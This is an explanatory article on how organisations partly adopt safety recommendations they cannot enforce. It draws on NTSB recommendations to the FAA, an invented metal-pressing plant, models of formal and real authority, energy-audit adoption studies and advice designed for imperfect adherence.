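# How organisations adopt safety recommendations they cannot fully enforce

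## What it means to advise on safety without the power to enforce

A safety recommendation is advice to take a specific action, given by someone who cannot force the recipient to take it. Accident investigators, consulting engineers, outside reviewers and the safety staff of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) all write such recommendations. Recipients carry them out in full, in part, late or not at all.

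In January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate, later issued 50 recommendations. Many went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules for civil aviation. In September 2026 the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026). The FAA (2026) had said in May that it went further than the board asked in keeping helicopters and airliners apart, and that some other recommendations would need new rules.

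A manufacturer might hire an analyst to review safety at a metal-pressing plant. The analyst recommends a guard on each of the five presses, a switch that stops the press when someone opens the guard, and a weekly test of the switches. The plant manager, who has a production target and has run these machines for twenty years, fits guards to two of the presses. The analyst cannot make him do more. Engineers who audit factories' energy use are in the same position.

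OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends safeguards for the company's most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, and may do so without the group's participation.

### The terms

Each of these advisers lacks a *decision right*, the recognised power to make a given choice, such as spending money, changing a procedure or delaying a launch. The people they advise often hold less of this power than the advisers suppose. The plant manager can buy guards out of the maintenance budget but may need head office to approve a new press. The NTSB asked the FAA for objective criteria, including the cost of living, for setting the level of each air traffic control facility. The Air Current reported that the FAA deferred to its collective bargaining process, in which it cannot settle terms alone.

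*Adherence* is how often, or how closely, people follow a recommendation. The familiar case is medicine, where adherence to long-term treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50 per cent by the World Health Organization's (WHO) reckoning. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, turn adherence into a number, θ, between 0 and 1, and treat what people do as a mixture:

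actual practice = θ × recommended practice + (1 − θ) × usual practice

At θ = 0.4, a press operator who should test the guard before every shift tests it before four shifts in ten, and otherwise starts up the way the crew always has.

*Partial adoption* means carrying out some parts of a recommendation, or applying it to some of the cases it covers. Installing guards but skipping the weekly test would be partial adoption, as would fitting guards to two presses out of five. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the NTSB whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse it, and must give reasons for whatever it refuses. Adoption rates can depend heavily on how partial adoption is counted. *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* examined the use of a list of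 checks that operating teams make before, during and at the end of an operation. Teams followed the list fully in 103 of 267 operations, partly in 69 and not at all in 95. The adoption rate is 39 per cent if only full use counts and 64 per cent if partial use counts too.

*Incremental adoption* is partial adoption that the recipient widens in steps as experience builds up. For example, the manager might guard two presses this spring and plan to guard the other three in the autumn if the first two keep up their output. A visitor in June would see the same two guarded presses if the manager had refused to guard the rest. The difference is whether the manager has set a date or condition for the next step.

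An *override* is a decision that departs from a recommendation the decision-maker has seen. A manager who never opened the analyst's report has not overridden it, and that problem needs a different remedy. Overrides can be the norm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71 per cent of the time.

*Deference* is following advice because of its source, without judging the case oneself. A manager defers, for example, by approving an analyst's whole list of recommendations because the analyst's firm has a good reputation. The written record would look the same if the manager had studied the list and agreed with it.

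### Formal and real authority

Advisers without the right to decide can still have a great deal of influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. An adviser can have real authority without formal authority by being better informed than the person who has the right to decide.

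Their model has a superior, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects and proposes one. Each puts effort into finding out what the possible projects would yield. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he proposed. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his proposal, because it benefits her on average and choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither finds out, she picks no project. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

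In an invented example for the plant, the manager works out the answer to a safety question three times in ten (E = 0.3) and the analyst eight times in ten. The analyst's proposal then prevails on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of questions, although the manager has the right to decide every one. If the manager also has to run a second plant and E drops to 0.1, the analyst's share rises to 72 per cent. Overload shifts control towards whoever has studied the question, and so does urgency, because it leaves the superior less time to check.

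A superior puts less effort into informing herself when she trusts her subordinate's aims. If her best project is worth B to her, his favourite is worth a fraction α of B on average, and he is informed with probability e, then informing herself is worth (1 − αe) × B to her. When e is 0.8, that is 28 per cent of B if α is 0.9, and 60 per cent if α is 0.5. A competent adviser whose aims are close to the decision-maker's therefore gets less scrutiny, which is how deference sets in.

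A superior who already knows the answer does not need the subordinate's knowledge, which limits his influence. Her interests limit it too, and here safety advice fits the model badly. Aghion and Tirole assume for most of the paper that the subordinate's favourite project leaves the superior no worse off than doing nothing. In a footnote, they consider the case where one of the projects would lose her money. She can then withhold approval until the subordinate has shown that his proposal is not that one. A press guard costs money and slows the press, and its benefit is an injury that does not happen. A manager under a production target may see doing nothing as a good option, so knowing more gives a safety adviser less control than it gives the model's subordinate.

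It helps if the decision-maker can check what the adviser knows. Aghion and Tirole call information hard when the other party can verify it instantly and at no cost, and soft when it amounts to a suggestion. A log of switches that failed on test is close to hard information. An analyst's feeling that the crew has grown careless is soft, so the manager must either defer to the analyst or refuse the advice.

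Outsiders find real authority difficult to measure. Counting how often deciders overrule an adviser is unreliable because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, people who expect to lose stop proposing. If nobody has overruled a safety committee in three years, the committee may effectively be making the decisions, or it may have stopped proposing measures it expects to be rejected.

### Why advice goes unenforced

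People tend to put unenforced advice down to missing legal power. That is one reason of three, and the remedies differ.

Some safety advisers have no legal power to enforce their recommendations. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* tells recipients, "We can only make recommendations." Recipients must reply to the board but need not comply. Such an adviser can try to persuade them or take the case to somebody who can compel them. The NTSB, for example, wanted aircraft to carry ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast. In November 2026, the leaders of the transport committees in Congress agreed in principle to require it, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*.

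In other cases the power to enforce exists, but nobody can see whether people comply. The checklist in *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* was mandatory, and the form was in 93 per cent of patients' charts, but staff had ticked every item on only 22 per cent of the forms. An inspector who checked only that the form was there would have been satisfied. Harsher penalties for a missing form would probably have put it in more charts but done little to get it completed. This kind of adviser needs a better view of the work itself, since even a complete form proves only that someone ticked the boxes.

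Some advisers could enforce their recommendations but would lose by it, because they depend on the people they would punish. If a safety officer could shut down a line whenever a crew reported a near miss, the crew would soon report fewer. Aghion and Tirole derive the condition under which a subordinate will help a superior become better informed. Once the superior is informed, she makes the choice, and the subordinate can expect some fraction β of what his own favourite would have given him. While she is uninformed, he gets his favourite with probability e, so he gains by informing her only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.8, an analyst gains by sharing what he knows only if the manager's own choice would give him more than 80 per cent of what his favourite would.

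In the model, subordination can make people tell their superiors more when their aims are close, so enforcement threatens the flow of information mainly when aims diverge. Evidence from real organisations is harder to find than formal results. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI's dismissal of the three of them had made former colleagues working on safety afraid to speak. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns. The three are parties to a dispute, and the power in question was an employer's, not an adviser's, but the fear they describe is what the model would predict.

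One adviser can face several of these obstacles at once. The analyst at the pressing plant has no power over the manager, will not be there to see whether anyone tests the switches, and needs the crew to talk freely on the next visit.

### When part of the advice is enough, and when it is not

A manager who adopts only part of a recommendation may be right. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe an algorithm at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that tells warehouse workers which size of box to use. The algorithm does not account for goods that fold or squash, and workers who knew this packed some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. Other workers used larger boxes, and the researchers who studied the warehouse suspected they were saving effort. People can override the same advice because they have better information or because they have a different aim.

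The car-parts merchants' overrides also had mixed results. They cut profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised it for products in their growth stage, where the tool had little sales history to go on. Neither case is about safety. A packer finds out within seconds whether the goods fit, but a manager who leaves three presses unguarded may go ten years without an injury and take that as proof of good judgement. Local knowledge is worth hearing in both settings, but its errors take much longer to show in the plant.

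Partial adoption does harm when the parts depend on one another. *Comparing compliance* reports a study by van Klei and colleagues of deaths around the time of surgery. Where teams completed the checklist, the odds of death were less than half the comparison level (odds ratio 0.44, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.70). Where they left it incomplete, there was no detectable benefit (odds ratio 1.09, 0.78 to 1.52). Some of that gap may come from differences between patients, since teams probably find it easier to finish the list in calm, planned operations. Even so, completing half the checklist may not give half the protection.

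The pressing plant could partly adopt the recommendation by covering fewer presses or by dropping one of its components. Guards on two presses protect the people who work at those two. Guards on all five with no switch tests could be worse than no guards, if a switch fails and an operator who trusts it reaches into a moving press. But covering fewer cases is reliably safe only when the cases are independent, and aircraft are not independent. An ADS-B receiver in an airliner doesn't show a helicopter that isn't broadcasting, and in November 2026 the negotiators in Congress had still not settled what to require of military aircraft. Partial adoption can also do harm in sequences of decisions, where Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from an algorithm's advice can leave people arbitrarily worse off than if they had always followed it or never had it.

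### The order of the work

An adviser first needs to find out who can make the decision, what that person already knows and what they would have to give up to make the change. If the plant manager can pay for guards but cannot stop the line for a weekly test, the adviser has to raise the test with whoever sets the production schedule, because even a well-argued letter to the manager will not help.

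The analyst next chooses what to recommend. A recommendation is only worth making if the recipient can follow it and if following half of it would still protect someone. An analyst who expects the recipient to guard only two presses can name the two most dangerous, and can list the guard and its switch test as a single item so that nobody does one without the other. The analyst then decides how to present the advice, including the wording, the order of the items, and perhaps a trial on one machine.

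People will override some of the advice, and the adviser should decide beforehand how to treat those overrides. At a minimum, the adviser should ask for a reason each time, to distinguish a packer who knew the goods would fold from one who wanted less work. Finally, someone has to record what the plant did. The manager's reply to the report is a start, but the record should be based on an inspection of the presses.

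## Finding out who decides and why they may adopt only part

The manager at the pressing plant may have guarded only two of the five presses because he could not approve a third guard. Suppose, using invented figures, that each guard and its switch cost $2,400 and that he can spend up to $5,000 of the maintenance budget without head office's approval. Two guards cost $4,800, so a third would need that approval. The analyst might think the manager half-hearted when he has bought as many guards as he is authorised to buy.

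### Listing the people behind one recommendation

One recommendation usually needs several decisions. Someone has to approve the money, someone has to change the procedure, and someone has to accept the remaining risk, both while the plant waits for the work and after it is done. An adviser can list these people before sending the recommendation, with a note of what each would gain and lose. For the five presses the list might look like this:

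| Decision | Who can make it | What that person gains | What that person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $12,000 on guards and switches | Finance director at head office | A smaller chance of a compensation claim | $12,000 of this year's capital budget |
| Stop each press for a weekly test | Production scheduler | Almost nothing | Output, and perhaps a delivery date |
| Make the test part of the crew's routine | Plant manager | Fewer injuries on his watch | Training time, and some goodwill |
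| Run unguarded presses until the guards arrive | Site director, or nobody in particular | Orders go out on time | Their reputation, if someone gets hurt |

The last row is the easiest to leave blank. A manager who fits guards to two of five presses has also decided to keep running the other three without them, and he may not have the authority to accept that risk for the company. The analyst can ask who does, and ask that person to put the decision in writing.

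Organisation charts are a poor guide to who decides, since formal and real authority often differ. It is better to ask about past cases, such as who approved the last purchase of this size, or who last stopped the line and what happened to them afterwards.

Research on energy-saving advice gives some idea of who decides on which recommendations. *Analysis of Energy-Efficiency Investment Decisions by Small and Medium-Sized Manufacturers* (Woodruff, Roop and colleagues, 1996) studied factories that had received free energy audits from the US Department of Energy. Plant staff usually decided on the cheaper recommendations, while more senior people, who knew less about the technical side, decided on the costly ones. In a survey of 104 firms, 58 per cent regarded anything over $5,000 as a large investment. Manufacturers also said that large projects had to go through the capital budget, so the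 money had to be found before the budget cycle began. Even a good recommendation that arrives a month too late may therefore wait a year for an answer.

Woodruff and colleagues also drew on a survey of 355 firms that compared the reasons for refusing advice with who had read the audit report. When refusals are weighted by the energy at stake, a corporate officer and the plant manager had both read the report in 55 per cent of refusals over a change to the production schedule, against 37 per cent of refusals in general. This pattern holds if refusals are weighted by money instead, but others do not. For example, a corporate officer was the only reader in 57 per cent of refusals over risk to plant or staff when weighted by money, but in 18 per cent when weighted by energy. The figures give some support to the study's advice to find out who will read the report and to present it differently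 to different people, but an adviser can't use them to predict who will raise which objection.

The table's second column leaves out the press operators because they have no right to decide anything. But they would do the testing, and if they are paid by the piece, every minute of it costs them money. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017) found a similar problem when they gave football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a new cutting die that got more pieces out of each sheet of material. A summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs field trials on poverty, puts the saving at about 1 per cent of costs, for firms with an average profit margin of 8 per cent. After 15 months only five firms were using the die. Most firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the cutters expected to work more slowly, and so earn less, while they learned to use it.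 Some of them told the owners that the die did not work.

The researchers then went back to 31 firms that had received the die. They reminded all the owners about it, and in about half the firms they also offered one worker at each stage of production a month's wages for showing the owner that he could use it. Of the 13 firms in each group that remained in the results, five in the bonus group and none in the other adopted the die within six months. The sample is small, but the difference is statistically significant. The owners had the authority to order the change and would have benefited from it, but they relied on information from workers who stood to lose. A plant manager whose crew tells him that guards jam the presses is in the same position, and so is an analyst who hears it from the manager.

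### A model of partial adoption

A textbook model of choice under risk helps to separate the reasons why a manager might adopt only part of the advice. It is an illustration, and the numbers do not come from a real plant. The manager picks a share a of the advice, between 0 and 1, to maximise

a·m − (r/2)·a²·s²

Here m is what he expects to gain from full adoption, say in thousands of dollars a year, s² is the variance of that gain (how widely the result might differ from what he expects), and r is how much he dislikes risk. Adopting half the advice halves the expected gain but quarters the variance. The first steps therefore add little risk, and each later step adds more than the one before. He stops where the next step's risk outweighs its gain:

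a* = m/(r·s²)

The result cannot exceed 1, and it cannot exceed the share of operations that the manager has the right to change.

If m = 10, s² = 400 and r = 0.05, then a* = 10/(0.05 × 400) = 0.5, so the manager adopts half the advice, even though he believes that adopting more would bring more gain on average. After allowing for risk, adopting half is worth 2.5 to him, while adopting all of it is worth 10 − 10 = 0, the same as ignoring the report.

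A trial on one press might halve the variance to 200. Then a* = 10/(0.05 × 200) = 1, and he would adopt the whole recommendation. A trial can settle only some doubts, such as whether the guards slow the presses. He would still be uncertain about next year's orders, and a bad trial result would also lower m.

Suppose the manager personally gains only 4 of the 10, perhaps because the savings go to head office. With the original variance, a* = 4/20 = 0.2. He adopts so little because he gets 40 per cent of the gain but carries all the risk. If he also carried only 40 per cent of the ups and downs, the variance he faced would be 0.16 × 400 = 64, the formula would give 4/3.2 = 1.25, and he would adopt everything. Head office could therefore get more adoption, without paying him anything, by promising not to hold a bad quarter against him.

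Finally, suppose that the manager may change only 30 per cent of operations, so a cannot exceed 0.3 whatever the evidence. At 0.3 the advice is worth 2.1 to him, against 2.5 if he could choose freely, so he has little reason to ask head office for a wider remit. After a trial that halves the variance, the advice would be worth 2.55 at his limit and 5 if he adopted it in full. A trial can't raise the limit, but it can give him a reason to ask head office to raise it.

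An outside adviser sees the same two guarded presses in all of these cases. The adviser should be able to tell which case it is by asking the manager what he would need to know before guarding the rest, who would have to sign off, and what would happen to him if it went wrong. The manager may also know something about the presses that the analyst does not, which would make his m lower than hers for good reason.

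The model also treats half the advice as worth half the gain, which is wrong for a guard without its switch test.

### Fear of the accident and fear of blame

So far, caution has only reduced adoption. Doubling r to 0.1 in the opening example would cut a* from 0.5 to 0.25. That is because the model treats doing nothing as safe, and running an unguarded press is not safe. Let v be the variance of accident losses when no press has a guard. If accidents on different presses are independent, guarding a share a of them leaves a variance of (1 − a)·v, and the manager maximises

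a·m − (r/2)·[a²·s² + (1 − a)·v]

which gives

a* = (m + r·v/2)/(r·s²)

If guards lose him money on average, so that m = −5, he would fit none in the earlier version. Here, with v = 400, s² = 400 and r = 0.05, he guards (−5 + 10)/20 = 0.25, or a quarter, of the presses. If he dislikes risk twice as much, the share rises to (−5 + 20)/40 = 0.375. Fear of the accident now makes him fit more guards, as the analyst wants. But if the insurer and head office would absorb the whole loss, his own v is zero and he fits none. Variance is a crude measure of a rare and terrible event, so the numbers show only the direction of the effect.

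Managers may also fear blame for the change itself. A manager who has guards fitted can be blamed if they hold up a big order, but nobody will ask why a press had no guard if it injures nobody this year. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019), in *C. Y. A.*, call a decision defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another for self-protection. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent admitted to at least one, and 17 per cent said that at least half were defensive.

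Managers were reporting their own behaviour, which few would be proud of, so the true figure may well be higher. They also passed the survey invitation down the hierarchy, and the researchers suspect that some who feared the answers never forwarded it. However, the survey covered only one organisation in one country, and managers may have differed in what they counted as defensive. The researchers identify blame as a major cause, since defensive decisions were more common in teams that respond to a failure by looking for the culprit. But a single survey can't rule out that managers who protect themselves also notice blame more.

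Defensive decisions differ from risk aversion, and Artinger and colleagues point out that such decisions can make an organisation take more risk. Their example is an investor who thinks an asset is overpriced but buys it because everyone else is buying. The industrial equivalent would be a manager who leaves the presses unguarded because all the other plants in the group do the same. Battini and Decarolis's *Defensive Administration* describes a similar problem among public officials, who may do nothing for fear that acting will harm them personally.

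Fear of blame can also lead organisations to adopt recommendations. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey in which 93 per cent of US doctors reported some form of defensive practice, such as ordering scans that patients did not need. Most of that is extra caution. But a manager who cares more about avoiding blame than about safety will tend to choose the parts of a recommendation that an inspector or a court can see. He may buy the guards and file the test forms without making sure that anyone does the tests.

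An adviser can change who would get the blame for doing nothing by sending a dated letter to a named person and requesting a written reply. This makes it harder to say later that nobody knew about the risk. But the letter may frighten its recipient into the kind of paper compliance just described, or into refusing such letters. It probably works best when it also takes some of the blame for the change off the manager, for instance by saying that the analyst expects output to fall in the first month.

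### Evidence from energy audits

The largest body of evidence on how managers treat advice they are free to refuse comes from the programme that Woodruff and colleagues studied. Since 1976 the US Department of Energy has paid university teams to give small and medium-sized factories free audits. The teams, made up of engineering students and their teachers, work from what are now called Industrial Assessment Centers. They collect the plant's energy bills, spend a day or two on site and send the manager a report. Some months later they telephone to ask what the plant has done. *Analysis of US Industrial Assessment Centers (IACs) implementation* (2025) covers 20,290 audits and 151,198 recommendations from 1981 to 2022. Plants implemented 47 per cent of the recommendations.

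That figure depends on what the plants told the auditors and how the auditors counted. In the records Woodruff and colleagues used, a plan to act within two years counted as implementation. They put the rate up to 1992 at a little over 50 per cent, or 61 per cent excluding records with no valid outcome. The telephone call also comes too early to record later changes. In the survey of 104 firms, 83 per cent of the measures plants had adopted were still in place some years later, and the plants had since adopted about 12 per cent of those they had first passed over. Some plants would have made the changes without an audit, though nobody knows how many.

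Anderson and Newell (2002), in *Information Programs for Technology Adoption*, examined how adopted recommendations differed from the rest. They used 38,920 energy projects recommended in 9,034 audits between 1981 and 2000. The average project cost $7,400 and was expected to save $5,600 a year, so it would pay for itself in little more than a year. Plants adopted 53 per cent of the projects. Most plants had received several recommendations, so Anderson and Newell could compare projects within the same plant and keep its general keenness or reluctance from distorting the result.

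Plants were more likely to adopt projects that paid back quickly, but the effect was smaller than one might expect. As the payback period (the cost divided by the yearly saving) rose from about nine days to nine years, adoption fell from roughly 65 to 40 per cent. Plants refused about a third of the projects that would have paid for themselves almost at once. Cost affected adoption more than savings did. A 10 per cent rise in cost cut the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while a 10 per cent rise in yearly savings added about 0.6.

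Anderson and Newell then estimated how quickly each plant required a project to recover its cost. For every plant that had accepted some projects and refused others, they set the threshold midway between the longest payback it had accepted and the shortest it had refused. The median threshold was 1.2 years, and they concluded that most plants required a payback of 15 months or less. For a project lasting ten years, a 15-month payback is equivalent to a hurdle rate (the lowest yearly return at which a manager will approve an investment) of about 80 per cent. A $10,000 project would have to save $8,000 a year to meet it.

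The midpoint is a rough measure, since many plants refused projects with shorter paybacks than some they accepted. Still, it agrees with what managers said when asked directly. In the survey of 104 firms, the typical threshold was a payback of 12 to 18 months. It is less clear that managers really demand a return of 80 per cent, because the auditors' estimates left out some costs, such as lost production and the time needed to manage the work. Managers who seem unreasonably impatient may have more accurate figures than the auditors. If a project's true cost were twice the estimate, a payback of 15 months would become two and a half years, and the return would be about 38 per cent.

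Anderson and Newell analysed 6,730 refused projects for which the auditors had recorded a definite reason, and classed 76 per cent of the refusals as economic. Lack of cash accounted for 10 per cent, and institutional reasons for 14 per cent, mostly a shortage of staff to analyse or carry out the project. Only 3 per cent of the projects ran into bureaucratic restrictions, such as the need for an executive's approval.

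"Economic" here covers "too expensive initially" (12 per cent), "unsuitable return on investment" (9 per cent), and changes to facilities, processes, operations, staffing or schedules. Those changes together account for about 28 per cent, or slightly less, because some projects had more than one reason. Woodruff and colleagues classified an earlier batch of 735 refusals differently and attributed about 47 per cent to production concerns or impracticality. An adviser who hears "it isn't economic" should ask whether the manager means the price or the disruption, because a cheaper guard won't help a manager who can't take the press out of production.

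The 3 per cent figure for bureaucratic restrictions probably understates how often advice reaches someone who can't approve it. A plant manager with a $5,000 spending limit might call a $12,000 project too expensive when head office would have funded it. The effect of cost alone is hard to pin down. In *A Probit Model of Energy Efficiency Technology Decision Making*, Boyd analysed 27,144 recommendations from the same programme and found that, at a similar payback, each extra $1,000 of cost lowered the chance of adoption by only 0.03 per cent. Boyd took this as a sign of limited resources or risk aversion, but on that estimate even an extra $100,000 would lower the chance by only about three points. Adoption seems to depend a good deal on things the auditors did not record.

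Adoption may depend partly on who dealt with the auditors. *Top management and the adoption of energy efficiency practices* (Blass, Corbett and colleagues, 2014) covers 5,779 recommendations from 752 audits by three centres in California and Ohio. The researchers obtained the job title of the main contact in each audit. The contact was a top operations manager, such as a vice president of manufacturing, in 41 audits, and a top manager with a general role, such as the owner or president, in another 135. The researchers allowed for each project's cost and savings, the plant's size and industry, and the order of the recommendations in the report, which also affects adoption.

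Plants whose contact was a top operations manager adopted 13.4 percentage points more of the recommended savings than other plants did. The difference was largest for disruptive recommendations. Plants with a top operations manager as the contact had a 44 per cent chance of adopting a recommendation to change a process or piece of equipment, compared with 31 per cent for other plants. Having a top operations manager as the contact made no difference for measures that the crew could carry out during routine maintenance. Having the owner or president as the contact made no difference either, perhaps because a president can approve the money but does not know how to fit the work around production.

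The study rests on 41 audits, so the 13.4-point difference could plausibly be anything from about 4 to 23 points. It is also a correlation, and a company that already cares about energy may be more likely to send its head of operations to meet the auditors. Blass and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, and they argue that auditors should want such a person involved either way. That argument goes too far, because if keen companies send their operations chief and would have adopted the advice anyway, auditors gain nothing by insisting that a reluctant company do the same, though asking takes little effort.

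### How far this carries over to safety

The rates do not carry over from energy advice to safety recommendations. The plants in the audit programme had signed up for advice, whereas the FAA did not ask the NTSB for its recommendations. An energy project also returns money to the firm that pays for it, while much of the benefit of a press guard goes to the operator, who avoids injury. Suppose that guarding all five presses costs $12,000 and prevents an injury that would cost the firm $240,000. If that injury has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected saving is $4,800 a year. The payback period is then two and a half years, which is too slow by the standards of the typical audited plant. The chance of injury would have to be at least 4 per cent a year for the guards to meet an 80 per cent hurdle rate.

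Many managers would buy the guards anyway, out of fear, decency or legal duty, motives that do not apply to energy projects. None of the audit studies measured how strong those motives are, so a safety adviser should not treat 47 per cent as normal or as a target.

The findings about disruption and about who takes part are more likely to apply to safety. Stopping a press to fit a guard loses as much output as stopping it to fit an efficient motor, and the same person knows how to work around the stoppage. It is therefore reasonable to look for someone senior who also understands the work, though the direct evidence is a correlation from energy audits. The finding about cutters' pay from the football makers' experiment should also hold for any safety measure that slows people who earn by the piece.

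A manager who replaces a motor can check the next few electricity bills for savings. If he tried a guard on one press for a month, he would learn how it affects output, which may be what was holding him back, but almost nothing about the injuries it prevents. For that he has to rely on the analyst or on accident records from many plants.

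## Choosing advice that still works when it is followed only in part

The analyst at the pressing plant now knows who can approve the guards and why the manager may fit them to only two presses, but she still has to choose what to recommend. The arrangement that would be safest if everyone cooperated may not be the best one to recommend.

### Why the best decision can be bad advice

Suppose the safest arrangement for a press is to fit a guard with a switch and test the switch every week. In this invented example, doing both gains the plant 10 units on a scale that weighs injuries against output. Fitting the guard but skipping the tests loses 12, because operators come to trust a switch that may have failed. A simpler measure, giving operators long tongs that keep their hands out of the press, gains 3.

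The crew carries out each step with probability θ, and there is nothing to test until the guard is on. They do both steps with probability θ² and stop after the guard with probability θ(1 − θ), so the two-step advice is worth

10θ² − 12θ(1 − θ) = θ(22θ − 12)

and the advice to use tongs is worth 3θ.

| θ | Guard and weekly tests | Tongs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
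| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

The two-step advice beats the tongs only when θ is above 15/22 (about 0.68), and it is worse than no advice when θ is below 12/22 (about 0.55). An analyst who assumed cooperation would recommend the guard and the tests, since 10 is more than 3.

Suppose the crew adopts whatever the analyst recommends with probability p, and tests the switch on an installed guard with probability q. Recommending the guard and tests is then worth p(22q − 12), and recommending the tongs is worth 3p. Both values are proportional to p, so the choice between them depends only on q. The analyst should recommend the guard and tests if q is above 0.68, even if she expects the manager to buy few guards.

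### Adjusting the advice to the adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend this reasoning to long sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment. The *baseline policy* is what the person does now in every situation that can arise, and the *recommended policy* is what the adviser would have them do. The person actually follows the *implemented policy*, which is the mixture of the two described earlier, with θ as the weight on the recommendation. Each action brings an immediate reward and also changes the situation the person faces next. The adviser looks for the recommended policy whose implemented version brings the most reward over time.

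The calculation needs only one change to the standard method for planning a sequence of decisions. The planner enters θ times the consequences of an action plus (1 − θ) times the consequences of usual practice, in place of the action's consequences alone, where θ is the probability that the advice is followed. She then works backwards from the last decision. At θ = 0.6, the crew will skip the tests on a press with a new guard four times in ten, so the press is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Tongs are worth 3, so she recommends them.

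Advice does most harm when it takes people into unfamiliar situations where their habits are bad. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, a doctor's usual practice leads safely to a good outcome. The adviser recommends a new treatment that she has never used, which leads to the same outcome and earns a small bonus of 0.1. But if she starts the new treatment and then follows her usual practice, the outcome is permanently bad.

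If a reward in the next period counts half as much as one now, her usual practice is worth 0.5 and the advice, followed perfectly, 0.55. If she follows it half the time, she gets 0.275, and she does better than before only if she follows it more than 95 per cent of the time. A wrong turn does more harm when the future counts for more. If each period counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, a doctor who follows the advice 99 per cent of the time still loses about 1.8 by pursuing the bonus. This example is the basis for Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's proof that the loss has no upper limit.

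They built that example to be as bad as possible, and their simulations of more ordinary problems gave smaller losses. In one, a machine wears out in stages until it breaks, and at each stage the operator can repair it or wait. The best plan for an operator who always complies is to wait through the first four stages and repair from the fifth. If operators would otherwise never repair the machine, this plan is still the best advice when θ is 0.88 or more. Below that, recommending it can lose up to 13 per cent of what the best advice would have earned. If operators already repair the machine once it has broken down, the worst loss is 4 per cent, and it falls to about 0.5 per cent when θ is above 0.35.

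In a similar simulation of drug doses, the worst loss was 6.5 per cent when doctors' usual practice was always to give the low dose, 1 per cent when it was the medium dose, and almost nothing when it was the high dose. So an adviser needs to know what people do when they ignore her advice, as well as how often they ignore it. At the plant, the loss of 12 comes from operators who trust an untested switch. If the crew hung a red tag on any guard with an overdue test, and operators then worked as if the guard were not there, that loss might fall to nothing. The two-step advice would then be worth 10θ² and would beat the tongs at any θ above 0.3.

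### What the method guarantees

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that advice chosen in this way never does worse, on average, than usual practice. The adviser can always recommend what people already do, which changes nothing whatever θ is, so the best recommendation must be at least as good as usual practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that the result stays the same or improves as θ rises, provided the adviser adjusts the advice to match. It is therefore still worth trying to raise adherence as well as adjusting the advice.

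The guarantee requires the adviser to be right about the consequences of each action and about usual practice, but a cautious estimate of θ is enough. If she knows only that θ lies in some range, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that she gets the best worst-case result by planning for the lowest value in it. Suppose the plant already has a weekly check of its fire doors, and the log shows that the crew did it in 30 of the last 40 weeks, an adherence of 0.75. At that level, recommending the guard and tests is better than recommending tongs, by 3.4 to 2.3. But 40 weeks is a small sample, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.86. At 0.60, recommending tongs is better. Recommending tongs as a precaution gives up about 3.4 if the true figure is 0.86, and gains only about 1 if it is 0.60.

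The log is useful because the crew would not have checked the fire doors unasked. When advice matches what people already do, it is impossible to tell from a log whether they were following the advice.

The adviser can ignore adherence when one choice has no effect on the next, as with patients who arrive separately, because the best decision is then also the best advice at any θ. Low adherence makes such advice less useful but not harmful. When choices do affect later ones, the best advice changes only at certain values of θ, such as 0.68 in the plant example, so a rough estimate of θ is often good enough.

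The mixture of advice and habit is a crude model of how people behave. Even so, the same recommendation is still the best one when a person's chance of following it varies in the most damaging way possible, provided it never drops below θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet do not prove this for people who decide at random, once and for all, whether to comply. If half of all crews do everything they are asked and the other half do nothing, the two-step advice is worth 5, while the formula with θ = 0.5 gives −0.5. An analyst who knows which kind of crew she has should use that knowledge instead of the average.

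People may also do something that is neither the advice nor their habit. A crew told to test the switches weekly may test them monthly. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for this by giving every possible response its own probability, which depends on the advice and the circumstances. In one of its examples, a driver receives a target acceleration and applies a different one. This approach is more realistic, but the adviser must estimate much more.

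### When easier advice wins

Adherence also depends on the advice itself, as people may accept a small change but ignore a drastic one. Suppose usual practice is worth 0, the best action is worth 10 and an easier action is worth 4. If people follow advice to take the best action 20 per cent of the time and the easier one 70 per cent of the time, recommending the best action yields 2 on average and recommending the easier one yields 2.8.

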